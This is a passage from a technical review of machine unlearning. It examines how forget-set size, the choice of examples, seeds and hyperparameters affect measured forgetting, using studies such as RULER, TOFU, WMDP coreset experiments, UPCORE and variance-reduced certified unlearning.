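In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) provide more direct evidence on the effect of size because they drew several forget sets at each of several sizes. They use the activations just before the output layer to measure what remains inside the network.

Their M2 score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, averaged over the forgotten records, minus the median similarity for retained records. A score of zero means that the two models' activations are as similar on forgotten records as on retained ones.

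Computing the M4 score doesn't require a retrained model. Each forgotten record is matched to the retained record most similar to it inside the unlearned model, and that similarity is ranked against the equivalent similarities for the retained records. M4 is the average of these ranks, from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the forgotten records rank in the middle of the retained records on average, while a higher score may mean that the model still holds information about them.

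For each of ten tabular datasets, such as medical and banking records, Cosma and Finke drew five random forget sets at each size and retrained a model for every draw. They tested four methods, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, and averaged each draw's results over five training seeds. The standard deviation of M4 across draws was as high as 0.112 when the forget set had 12 or fewer records, and at most 0.015 when it had 1,000 or more.

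Much of this decline could come from averaging alone. If the ranks of individual records were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of n ranks would have a standard deviation of 0.29/√n, however stable the unlearning method was. The last column of the table applies this formula to three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Forget records | Measured spread of M4 | Spread from averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
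| Wine Quality | 12 | 0.112 | 0.083 |
| Wine Quality | 63 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Wine Quality | 127 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Breast Cancer | 10 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| Breast Cancer | 22 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| Breast Cancer | 45 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Bank Marketing | 361 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Bank Marketing | 1,808 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Bank Marketing | 3,616 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The measured spreads are about as large as averaging alone would produce, and some are smaller. Cosma and Finke also found that retrained and unlearned models had about the same M4 scores on each dataset, so the scores depended mainly on the data. The wider spread at small sizes is therefore weak evidence that the methods themselves became less stable.

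M2 averaged between about −0.001 and −0.005 across the methods, but its standard deviation between draws reached 0.0048 with ten records. A different draw can therefore change its sign, which is a problem for anyone checking a deletion request.

Exact retraining shows the same pattern. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers after removing ten different random forget sets of each size. The standard deviation of forget accuracy fell from 0.69 points when they removed 1% of the data to 0.20 when they removed 20%. Because this variation occurs without any approximate method, a study of unlearning should compare the spread of its results with that of retrained models at the same forget-set size.

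### Different examples, same size

Fan and colleagues mainly studied how much the choice of examples matters among forget sets of the same size. To find the images whose influence is hardest to remove, they gave every training image a weight, then alternated between unlearning the images with high weights and raising the weights of images that the unlearned model still classified correctly. They called the result a worst-case forget set.

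A model retrained without these images still classified all of them correctly, but misclassified about 5% of randomly chosen images. These are apparently typical images that the original model had barely memorised, so leaving that model unchanged would be nearly right.

The table shows the average gap from retraining when Fan and colleagues removed 10% of CIFAR-10. The gap combines forget, retain and test accuracy with a membership-inference score, which measures how much the forgotten images look like images the model never trained on.

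| Method | Random images | Worst-case images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Random labelling | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 |

Random labelling, SalUn and boundary shrinking all give forget images wrong labels, and all three did far worse on the worst-case set. A wrong label on a typical image conflicts with the many similar images in the retain set. With random labelling and SalUn, nearly all of the difference came from the membership score, while accuracy stayed close to the retrained model's. With boundary shrinking, retain accuracy also fell, from 94.29% with random forget images to 78.34% with the worst-case set.

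SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained data and diverge from them on forgotten data, had the opposite result. Its retain accuracy was 88.31% ± 19.78 over random draws and 98.65% ± 0.33 on the worst-case images. A forget set that is hard for one method can be easy for another, so any ranking of forget sets by difficulty has to specify the method.

These forget sets contained thousands of images. A random sample of that size includes both typical and unusual images, but five photographs could easily all be of one kind, so which images are drawn probably matters more when the set is small. Fan and colleagues treated each forget set as everything to be forgotten. If five photographs instead stand in for all cats, typical ones may be the most useful, because they share more with the cat images that the method doesn't receive.

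### Adding the forget-set draw to the formula

Lanyon and colleagues' formula has no term for the choice of forget examples, but it can be extended. Suppose an experiment trains I models, draws K forget sets of the same size, and runs the method J times on every combination of model and forget set. The variance of the average is then

V_train / I + V_draw / K + V_both / (I × K) + V_unlearn / (I × K × J)

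V_draw is the variance between forget sets after averaging over models and runs. V_both is the variance from forget sets that cause problems for some models but not others. This extension is standard statistics and does not come from their paper.

With only one forget set, adding models or runs cannot reduce V_draw. In a hypothetical example, the standard deviations are 10 points for the training seed, 20 for the draw and 5 for the unlearning seed, and V_both is zero. The average over ten models, each run ten times on one shared forget set, has a standard deviation of 20.3 points. Testing each model once on each of the same ten forget sets also takes 100 runs, but reduces the standard deviation to 7.1 points.

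V_draw depends on the size of the forget set. If the target is every cat and the developer supplies all 5,000 cat images, V_draw is zero because there is only one way to choose them. It is probably largest when the developer supplies only a handful of images.

If the target is always the whole class, measuring V_draw requires only one reference model for all draws, retrained without any cats. But if each draw is a separate deletion request, each needs its own retrained model, as in Cosma and Finke's experiment.

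Changing every seed at once, as Andreou and colleagues did, gives a fair estimate of the average and total spread. To find out which factor causes the spread, an experiment has to test the same models and forget sets in different combinations.

### How little three seeds reveal

To show that a method becomes less stable with fewer examples, an experiment has to estimate the spread itself, which takes more runs than estimating an average. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is a multiple of the measured one:

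| Independent runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × | 6.3 × |
| 5 | 0.60 × | 2.9 × |
| 10 | 0.69 × | 1.8 × |
| 75 | 0.86 × | 1.2 × |

In Zhao, Lin and Zhao's test of gradient ascent, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.06 with ten forget examples and 0.02 with 80. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 0.03 to 0.38 and from 0.01 to 0.13. A test comparing the two variances gives a p-value of 0.2. With three runs at each size, one standard deviation has to be more than 6.2 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With six runs at each size, a ratio of three would be just enough.

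Using few seeds also makes it hard to interpret results where the spread seems not to depend on forget-set size. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, ran three language-model methods with three seeds each on TOFU's forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 examples. As the forget set grew, the spread of SimNPO's overall score fell from 0.018 to 0.012, while that of their own method, EASE, stayed at about 0.01. The spread of ULD's forget quality rose from 0.029 to 0.052. These differences are too small to establish a trend, but three seeds could easily have missed a real one.

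When a method either works or collapses, its results are far from normally distributed, and a few runs may miss the collapses. If a method collapses in 6% of runs, three independent runs have an 83% chance of all succeeding, and ten runs have a 54% chance. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 49 runs.

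## How is sensitivity to the number of examples tested, and what can the tests mistake for instability?

Repeating an experiment makes its result more precise but doesn't show why the result changes with the size of the forget set. When researchers supply more examples, they often also increase the amount to be forgotten and the number of items used to compute the score. Either change can make small forget sets look unstable even if the method works equally well at every size.

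### What changes along with the forget set

Some experiments keep the target fixed and change only the number of examples supplied. In the UnAct sweep, the target was always a whole image class. Zhao, Lin and Zhao likewise supplied 10 to 80 examples of a behaviour that 799 poisoned examples had created. The retrained model and the test items stay the same at every size, so a worse score with fewer examples means the method did worse at the same task. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which keeps sampling noise in the measured accuracy below 1.6 percentage points, whether the method receives one image or 5,000. However, this design alone can't show whether the method did worse because it lacked information, training steps or suitable settings.

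In other experiments, the forget set is always the whole target, so both grow together. Lin and colleagues used ZeroUnlearn to make a language model forget between 10 and 1,000 facts, then tested it on those same facts. This design suits a developer who expects deletion requests of different sizes, but each size is a different task. A worse average may mean that more facts are harder to remove, and a wider spread may mean only that the score averages fewer facts, as in Cosma and Finke's experiment. Neither result shows how well ten facts can stand in for 1,000.

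Image-classification studies often remove a percentage of the training data. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, removed between 5% and 50% of CIFAR-10 to test their method, SALA. The target grows here too, but the retain set also shrinks enough to change the reference. The retrained model's test accuracy fell from 94.65% with 5% of the data removed to 92.68% with 50% removed. Even 5% is about 2,500 images, so these results provide little evidence about forgetting a handful of images.

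| Experiment | Target | Forget set | Settings at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnAct sweep | Fixed (one class) | 1 to 5,000 images | Frozen, then α re-selected for SSD |
| RapidUn | Fixed (one behaviour) | 10 to 80 examples | Forgetting strength frozen |
| ZeroUnlearn | Grows | 10 to 1,000 facts | One formula, with no learning rate or epochs to choose |
| TOFU benchmark | Grows | 40, 200 or 400 questions | Depends on the study |
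| SALA | Grows while the retain set shrinks | 5% to 50% of the training data | Frozen for SalUn, re-selected for SALA |

Retuning a method's settings at each set size gives a better idea of what the method can achieve than keeping them fixed, but only if the tuning uses information a developer would have.

### Ten facts or 1,000

Lin and colleagues tested ZeroUnlearn on Llama-3.2-3B with MCF, a dataset of factual statements, and ZSRE, a dataset of questions. The recall score measures how far the model still gives the original answers, so lower is better. The neighbouring-facts score measures how well it keeps related facts that it should not forget, so higher is better. All figures are percentages, and the fourth column gives the spread in MCF recall that chance alone would produce with a limited number of examples.

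| Facts forgotten | MCF recall | MCF neighbours | MCF spread from counting | ZSRE recall | ZSRE neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 ± 3.00 | 20.60 | 3.1 | 24.82 ± 13.60 | 28.51 |
| 25 | 0.80 ± 1.60 | 17.52 | 1.8 | 24.97 ± 5.39 | 27.25 |
| 50 | 0.40 ± 0.80 | 14.90 | 0.9 | 27.85 ± 3.87 | 27.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 ± 0.81 | 14.72 | 0.7 | 26.74 ± 2.13 | 27.78 |
| 200 | 0.90 ± 0.70 | 13.29 | 0.7 | 26.53 ± 1.82 | 26.98 |
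| 500 | 3.25 ± 0.43 | 12.53 | 0.8 | 24.23 ± 0.11 | 24.39 |
| 1,000 | 6.73 ± 0.42 | 12.20 | 0.8 | 20.67 ± 0.34 | 20.48 |
| Unedited model (1,000 facts) | 22.10 | 20.59 | – | 33.76 | 29.55 |

A single fact can produce what looks like severe instability on MCF, where the standard deviation at ten facts is three times the average. If ten runs each try to forget ten facts and one fact survives in one run, nine runs score 0% and the other scores 10%, which gives an average of 1.00% and a standard deviation of 3.00 percentage points.

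Lin and colleagues used ten seeds in their main 50-fact experiments but don't give the number of runs for this comparison. The MCF results for 25 and 50 facts fit ten runs, with one surviving fact in each of two runs. The result for 500 facts doesn't, because 3.25% of the 5,000 facts in ten runs is 162.5, which isn't a whole number. It fits four runs (65 facts out of 2,000) or eight, so the larger sizes probably had fewer runs. This arithmetic assumes that each MCF fact is scored as either recalled or forgotten. The paper defines the score as an average probability, but its MCF figures look like counts.

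If each of n facts independently has a probability p of surviving, the share that survives has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This binomial noise occurs even if the method works equally well on every set of facts. With p = 1%, its standard deviation is 3.1 points for ten facts and 0.3 points for 1,000. The measured MCF spreads are close to the binomial prediction for up to 200 facts and below it for 500 and 1,000, so they are not evidence that ZeroUnlearn is less stable with fewer facts.

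Scores on MCF are noisier when the forget set is small, but the average gets worse as the forget set grows. Recall rises from 0.50% at 100 facts to 6.73% at 1,000, while accuracy on neighbouring facts falls from 14.72% to 12.20%. One likely reason is that ZeroUnlearn's projection leaves less room for the edit as the number of facts rises.

On ZSRE, the model gets worse at answering questions generally as the number of facts rises from 100 to 1,000. Recall falls from 26.74% to 20.67%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts falls even more, from 27.78% to 20.48%. Judged by recall alone, this decline would look like better forgetting, which is the opposite trend.

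The ZSRE spread of 13.60 points at ten facts is also higher than expected, since scaling the spreads at 25 to 200 facts by 1/√n predicts about 7 to 9 points. It could be mistaken for ordinary binomial variation because ten yes-or-no items averaging 24.82% would have almost the same spread, 13.7 points. But if there were ten runs, ZSRE can't use yes-or-no scoring, because 100 such items would give a whole-number percentage, and partial scores usually vary less than yes-or-no ones.

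This is the table's only sign of extra instability at a small size, and it is weak because, with ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread starts at 9.4 points, barely above the prediction. A third dataset, MQUAKE, shows no such excess. Its spread was 9.9 points with ten facts, 2.5 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000, close to the 9.9, 3.1 and 1.0 expected from averaging.

A better check is to score the unedited model on each draw as well. Lin and colleagues did this for Qwen-3-4B with ten draws of 50 facts. The spread across draws was 2.97 points before unlearning and 2.80 after on ZSRE, and 3.60 before and 3.64 after on MQUAKE. Almost all of this variation could therefore come from differences in how well the model already answered the questions in each draw.

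On MCF, the unedited Qwen model's spread was 4.45 points. ZeroUnlearn's spread was zero, but only because its recall was zero in every run, as with random labelling on whole classes. Comparing spreads therefore favours methods that forget everything, including those that destroy the model.

### When an average hides the effect of size

The SALA experiments show that the effect of forget-set size can depend on the measure used. For each image, Xiao and colleagues compared the distribution of the model's confidence over many unlearning runs with the distribution over many retrained models. Distribution non-overlap (DNO) is the share of the two distributions that doesn't overlap. It ranges from zero, when unlearning and retraining give the same distribution, to one, when the two distributions have nothing in common. The researchers average DNO over images, counting each image both as a forgotten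 one and as a retained one.

| Share of data forgotten | SalUn, tug-of-war score | SalUn, DNO | SALA, DNO | Retraining, DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

SalUn's tug-of-war score, which uses only average accuracies, hardly changes as the forget set grows. But SalUn's DNO rises from 0.56 to 0.91, so its treatment of individual images is closest to that of a retrained model when the forget set is smallest.

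DNO needs several observations of each image in each role. At 20%, the experiment used 64 different tasks, so each image was in the forget set about 13 times on average. The other three sizes had only eight runs each. If those runs used different random forget sets, each image would be in the 5% forget set only 0.4 times on average, and only about 6% of images would be in it at least twice, the minimum for estimating a spread. The paper doesn't report whether the forget sets changed between runs. Still, noise in DNO probably doesn't explain SalUn's trend, because retraining scored between 0.04 and 0.07 at every size.

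The amount of training might explain it. Xiao and colleagues kept SalUn's settings fixed, so a larger forget set probably led to more forgetting updates. The running times can't confirm this, because the times listed for 20% and 50% are identical to a hundredth of a second.

SALA's steadier DNO has several possible causes. The method adds a loss that pulls each image's score towards its expected value after retraining. It also tries ten learning rates for a few steps each, keeps the one that puts the most images within their expected ranges, and stops once at least 95% are within range. Since SalUn's settings weren't re-selected in this way, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the new loss from that of re-selecting the settings.

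An unlearning method's settings can affect its score far more than the size of the forget set. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues ran SalUn with five learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the best and worst tug-of-war scores differed by 0.55. Increasing the forget set tenfold changed the score by only 0.01. So a learning rate that suits one size slightly better than another could easily create an apparent effect of size or hide a real one.

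A change of reference can also look like instability. SALA's DNO was 0.17 ± 0.06 when it removed 1,000 images as the first of eight deletion requests, and 0.14 ± 0.006 when it removed 10,000 images in the main experiment. The larger spread may not be due to the smaller forget set, because the two experiments probably measured DNO against different references. Retraining had a DNO of exactly zero in the deletion-request test and 0.06 in the main experiment.

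### Passing a test because it has few questions

TOFU has 20 questions on each of its 200 fictional authors, so its forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions cover 2, 10 and 20 authors. Forget quality, its main measure of forgetting, is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on how well the method worked.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) explains that the calculation starts from a truth ratio for each question. This ratio compares the probability that the model gives to a reworded correct answer with the probability it gives to a similar wrong one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap, D, between the cumulative distributions of the ratios from the unlearned model and from a retrained model. If 60% of the questions have a ratio below some value in one model and 30% do in the other, the gap at that value is 0.30.

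With n questions per model, the difference is significant at the 5% level when D is larger than about

1.36 × √(2/n)

| Questions | Gap needed for significance | p-value if the gap is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A method that always left a gap of 0.15 would pass easily with 40 questions and fail with 200 or 400. CALIBURN showed this pattern, so its pass on the smallest split doesn't show that it forgets two authors better than ten.

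With 40 questions, the gap can take only 41 values, so it can be calculated from the p-value. Newatia and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.0030 for the unedited model on the 40-question split, which corresponds to a gap of 16/40, or 0.40. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.054 for a gap of 12/40, or 0.30, so a method can pass after closing only a quarter of the original gap. With 400 questions, a gap of 0.30 would have a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵.

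The p-values also exaggerate small differences between methods. NPO's p-value of 0.58 and RELOAD's 0.40 come from gaps of 7/40 and 8/40, which differ by 1/40, the smallest difference the test can measure. Gradient ascent's gap is also only 1/40 smaller than the unedited model's, but its p-value of 0.0068 is more than twice as large. These p-values are all approximate because the test assumes independent observations, but both models answer the same questions, and the 40 questions concern only two authors.

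Forget quality, like distance to retraining, doesn't distinguish too much forgetting from too little. Dorna and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their privacy scores, where higher is better. Gradient ascent with retain-set training scored 0.003 after forgetting far more than a retrained model would have. IdkNLL, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, forgot too little and scored 0.17.

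*OpenUnlearning*, by Dorna and colleagues, three of whom also created TOFU, partly responds to criticism of TOFU and similar benchmarks. They acknowledge a position paper in which Thaker and colleagues call such benchmarks weak measures of progress, and they agree that the field needs more realistic ones. They also point out that TOFU tests models on questions from the training data, so they added reworded versions.

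One study rated 12 measures of forgetting by how well each separated 30 models trained on the target data from 30 trained without it. It also checked whether apparent forgetting survived compressing the model's weights to four bits or briefly retraining the model on the forget set. A modified truth ratio separated the models best, scoring 0.95 out of 1, but scored only 0.43 on the retraining check. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest, had the best overall rating.

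The assessment by Dorna and colleagues supports the truth ratio as a way to detect knowledge, but it doesn't address the sample-size problem. It used only the 400-question split, and forget quality wasn't among its 12 measures. Reporting D with a confidence interval alongside the p-value would show whether a pass reflects close agreement with retraining or too few questions.

### A protocol for testing small forget sets

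To test whether a method can remove the class "cat" from a CIFAR-10 classifier using 1, 5, 25, 100 or 500 photographs, researchers should keep the target fixed at all 5,000 cat training images and score every run on the same large test set. They could train ten classifiers with different seeds, plus a reference model trained without cats for each seed. At Lanyon and colleagues' training times, these 20 models would take about five to seven hours on one GPU.

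At each size, the researchers should draw ten sets of photographs and use every set with each of the ten classifiers. These 100 combinations would let them separate the effect of the photographs from that of the training seed. If the method has random steps, they also need to run unlearning at least twice for some combinations to estimate the effect of the unlearning seed.

The experiment should then run twice, once with the settings that worked best for the whole class and once with settings re-selected for each size. To avoid rewarding lucky choices, the researchers should re-select on one group of draws and report results on another. They should also choose the settings without consulting the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues did this, giving each method 27 tuning trials and choosing among them using only measures of memorisation and general performance. They found that how the settings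 were chosen could significantly change how methods ranked. Gradient-based methods also need one comparison with the number of epochs fixed and one with the number of steps fixed.

Researchers should set cut-offs for collapse and under-forgetting in advance and report how often each occurs. Dorna and colleagues, for example, excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general performance because they considered them unusable. Plotting retain accuracy against forget accuracy for every run would also show whether an average combines successful runs with collapsed ones.

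A small target needs a different version of this protocol. If a photographer asks a developer to remove five pictures, there is no larger set of target images to test on, and misclassifying one picture lowers forget accuracy by 20 points. Researchers need to test many different sets of five, retrain a model for each, and score the unedited model on every set. Recording the model's probability for the correct class, instead of whether its answer is right or wrong, would usually reduce the noise.

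A language model may seem to have forgotten something until the wording of the question changes, so Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) include reworded questions in *Learning What to Forget*. But ten versions of one question still test only one fact, so they don't replace additional draws.

Relearning tests also need a fixed number of relearning examples. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) retrain the unlearned model on the forget set for a fixed number of steps and add up how far its error remains above the lowest achievable level. A larger total means slower relearning. Since a network can memorise five photographs much faster than 5,000, relearning from the original forget set would make small sets look less thoroughly forgotten. When the target is a whole class, using the same relearning images for every forget-set size avoids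 this problem.

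## Why do some studies find that a few examples are enough?

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut forget sets as drastically as in the experiments in which SSD failed. On two standard language-model benchmarks, unlearning 5% of the forget set still worked about as well as unlearning all of it, even when they picked the 5% at random. They call this the coreset effect, because a coreset is a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset.

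### Thirty documents instead of 600

One of the benchmarks, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), tests whether a model can still answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The usual forget set has 600 documents on each subject, so 5% is 30 documents and 1% is six. The aim is to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, and even the full 600 documents contain only a sample of it.

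Pal and colleagues tested two methods on Zephyr-7B, an open language model. One was NPO. The other, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), picks one layer of the network and a random vector u, then minimises

average of ‖h(t) − c × u‖² over forget tokens + λ × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

Here h(t) is the layer's activation for token t, h₀(t) is the original model's activation, and c and λ are settings. The first part of the loss scrambles the model's representation of the forget text, and the second keeps its representation of other text close to the original model's. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a stopping point, because the forgetting part of the loss reaches zero when h(t) equals c × u.

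The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions in percent, with standard deviations over five random subsets. Guessing scores 25%.

| Forget documents | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, cybersecurity | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.65 | 64.65 | 44.49 | 44.49 |
| 600 | 30.54 | 25.89 | 26.43 | 31.81 |
| 60 | 27.57 ± 1.34 | 25.50 ± 1.22 | 26.04 ± 0.74 | 31.79 ± 2.69 |
| 30 | 27.97 ± 1.78 | 27.53 ± 1.23 | 26.68 ± 0.79 | 32.81 ± 4.17 |

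Unlearning with 30 documents preserved general knowledge about as well as unlearning with 600. After RMU removed the biology knowledge, accuracy on MMLU was 56.69% with 30 documents and 57.48% with 600, compared with 58.48% before unlearning. RMU worked even with six documents, whereas NPO needed about 30.

The smaller subsets needed many more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the 600 documents, but Pal and colleagues gave it 20 passes through 30 documents and 100 passes through six, so the model processed 600 documents in every case. They found that the effect appeared only with this extra training and six documents took more than 70 passes to match the full set. A developer who kept the usual single pass would have seen under-forgetting on the same benchmark.

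In the other benchmark, MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation), a model must forget Harry Potter books or news articles. On the news articles, the number of passes seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. NPO cut the model's verbatim recall score from 58.29 to 7.36 with 12 passes over 5% of the articles, but only to 20.54 with five passes over 10%.

Results also varied far more between random subsets of the news articles. With 5% of them, RMU lowered the score for knowledge of the news from 62.93 to 12.95 ± 17.17. The score can't fall below zero, so a spread larger than the average suggests that RMU removed nearly all the knowledge with most subsets and little with at least one. For example, four scores near 4 and one near 47 would give about these figures. When the 5% was chosen in three non-random ways, the scores were 49 to 52, while a retrained model scored 33.32.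 So the choice of examples made a large difference even in the main study that found a few examples to be enough.

Such differences are harder to see on WMDP because most of its scores are close to 25%, and further forgetting can't lower them much. The largest spread in the table, 4.17 points, is for NPO on cybersecurity, where the average score was furthest above 25%.

Pal and colleagues mostly judge a subset by whether it matches the full forget set, which is an easier standard than matching a retrained model. NPO reduced the score for knowledge the model should keep from 67.01 to 31.33 with all the Harry Potter text, and to 36.19 with 5% of it. The subset did as well as the full set, but a retrained model scored 74.50, so both unlearning runs had badly damaged the model.

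### A few words carry most of the effect

To explain the coreset effect, Pal and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to mark every word in the biology documents related to chemistry, biology or disease. They deleted the rest and ran RMU on the marked keywords for 300 passes, which produced most of the forgetting. A random 5% of the documents contained about 14% of the full set's keywords, because common technical terms recur across documents.

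That still leaves 86% of the keywords out of the subset, so forgetting must spread from the terms the method processed to terms it didn't. RMU could do this by scrambling whatever the network represents as biology. One of the forget documents is ordinary medical prose about urinary infections, and the models continued it with gibberish whether they had unlearned from all 600 documents, the 5% subset or the keywords. A few examples may be enough to locate a whole subject, but separating dangerous biology from ordinary medicine would probably take more.

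Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, kept the documents but degraded each one. They hid random words, had a language model paraphrase the text, or added a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-written. With clean documents, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.86% to 32.29%. Accuracy fell to 33.82% with 30% of the text hidden, 31.42% with paraphrases, and 31.34% or 32.21% with two kinds of watermark. Forgetting weakened when they hid more than about 30% of the text. It also weakened with a stronger watermark that garbled the text, leaving accuracy at 37.64%.

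Models unlearned with clean documents and those unlearned with degraded documents also failed on largely the same questions. More than 93% of their errors overlapped, whereas roughly 68% would overlap at these accuracies if the errors were unrelated.

Wang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the keywords, most of which survived. Repetition helps, since a term that appears twice in a document has a 91% chance of remaining at least once when 30% of the words are hidden. But every document still contributed some text, so the experiment is evidence of redundancy within documents and provides little evidence about using only a few documents. Like Pal and colleagues, they tested only RMU and NPO.

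### Why a smaller, more uniform set can do less damage

In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) removed examples from the forget set to protect the rest of the model. They had noticed that forgetting a topic did more damage when the model's internal representations of the topic's facts were widely spread. The correlation between this spread and the model's remaining utility was −0.714 across topics.

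UPCORE records the model's activations for each question and looks for outliers with an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that end up alone after unusually few splits. UPCORE drops the most isolated 10%, and the rest can be used with any unlearning method. Each topic had about 400 facts, so about 360 remained.

The table shows results from ten epochs of gradient ascent with retain data on Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

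| Forget set | Facts to forget | Neighbouring facts | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Whole topic | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

Dropping a random 10% of the forget set improved overall utility a little, and dropping the outliers improved it much more. UPCORE's set was safer than the other two, but all three badly damaged neighbouring facts.

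A likely reason is that facts about one subject can have similar gradients. If 100 facts do, changing the weights in one direction can suppress them all. Adding ten unrelated facts with different gradients means changing the weights in ten more directions, and any of these changes may also damage knowledge the model should keep. The ten facts make the forget set only 10% larger but could cause much of the damage.

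With gradient ascent, the model also forgot outliers that UPCORE had dropped from the forget set, even though it was not trained to forget them. Its score on these facts fell from 1.00 to 0.053. The score on dropped facts fell further, to 0.022, when Patil and colleagues chose them at random, as one would expect if outliers have less in common with the rest. They never dropped more than half of a topic, which would leave about 200 facts, so UPCORE is not evidence about forget sets of five or ten.

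This approach suits removing a topic better than fulfilling a personal deletion request, where the outliers may be the very records that the model has memorised. *PeriUn* (2026) does nearly the opposite and forgets only peripheral samples, on the grounds that removing a few samples may be enough to imitate retraining. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, similarly leave out examples that had little influence on the model, and cut unlearning time by up to about half without worse results.

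### Why a small target should be easier

If the forget set is the whole target, theory predicts that a smaller one is easier to unlearn, because removing a few of many training examples barely changes the result of retraining. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)—Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, prove a result of this kind under three assumptions about the loss on every example:

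- It is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction and so has a single minimum.
- It is smooth, so its gradient doesn't change abruptly.
- Its gradient is never longer than a constant L.

Let r be the share of the training data to forget, and let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss on all the data. At that minimum, the gradients of the two parts cancel:

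(1 − r) × retain gradient = −r × forget gradient

The forget gradient is at most L long, so the retain gradient at θ* is at most L × r/(1 − r). Strong convexity means that the retain gradient grows by at least μ for each unit of distance from the retrained model's weights. Those weights must therefore lie within

r/(1 − r) × L/μ

of θ*. For five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, r/(1 − r) is 0.0001, and for a whole class it is 0.11. The bound for five images is about 1,100 times smaller.

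Van Waerebeke and colleagues' method, variance-reduced unlearning (VRU), takes small steps towards the retrained weights without leaving this region. At each step it draws one retain example and one forget example, and follows

retain gradient now − retain gradient at θ* − r/(1 − r) × forget gradient at θ*

The last two terms cancel on average, so they don't bias the step. They remove most of its noise because the two retain gradients come from the same example and are nearly equal close to θ*. Finally, VRU adds random noise to the weights to hide the remaining difference from retraining. The added noise is proportional to r/(1 − r), and the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the square of that ratio.

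One experiment tested VRU on logistic regression with handwritten digits, using 30 random forget sets at each size. When the forget set was less than 1% of the data, VRU's excess loss on the retained data was more than ten times lower than that of the other certified method and of retraining with the same computing budget. In a separate comparison with 10% of the data removed, uncertified methods had a lower excess loss than VRU because VRU had to add more noise.

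Other theory on convex losses also treats large deletions as the hard case. Sekhari and colleagues introduced deletion capacity in 2021. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates it as the largest number of examples a certified method can forget while keeping the model's excess error within a set limit. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the best earlier guarantee shrank in proportion to 1/d^(1/4), where d is the number of weights. The paper proves a guarantee that doesn't depend on d. This work sets no minimum number of examples.

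Experiments with language models partly support this. ZeroUnlearn damaged neighbouring facts more as the number of forgotten facts grew, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that general performance was fairly stable between 50 and 100 forget examples but fell more with larger sets.

A small target can still be impossible to remove accurately if the developer has no other data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different results after the same deletion. For example, a "model" might store only the median of its data. The datasets {1, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 100} both have a median of 5, but deleting the 1 changes the medians to 5.5 and 52.5. The stored 5 and the deleted 1 are not enough to determine which new median is correct.

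### Why the theory doesn't protect SSD

The loss of a deep network isn't strongly convex. It has many minima, and retraining can end at one far from θ* even if only one photograph is removed. Van Waerebeke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their proof assumes training reached the exact minimum.

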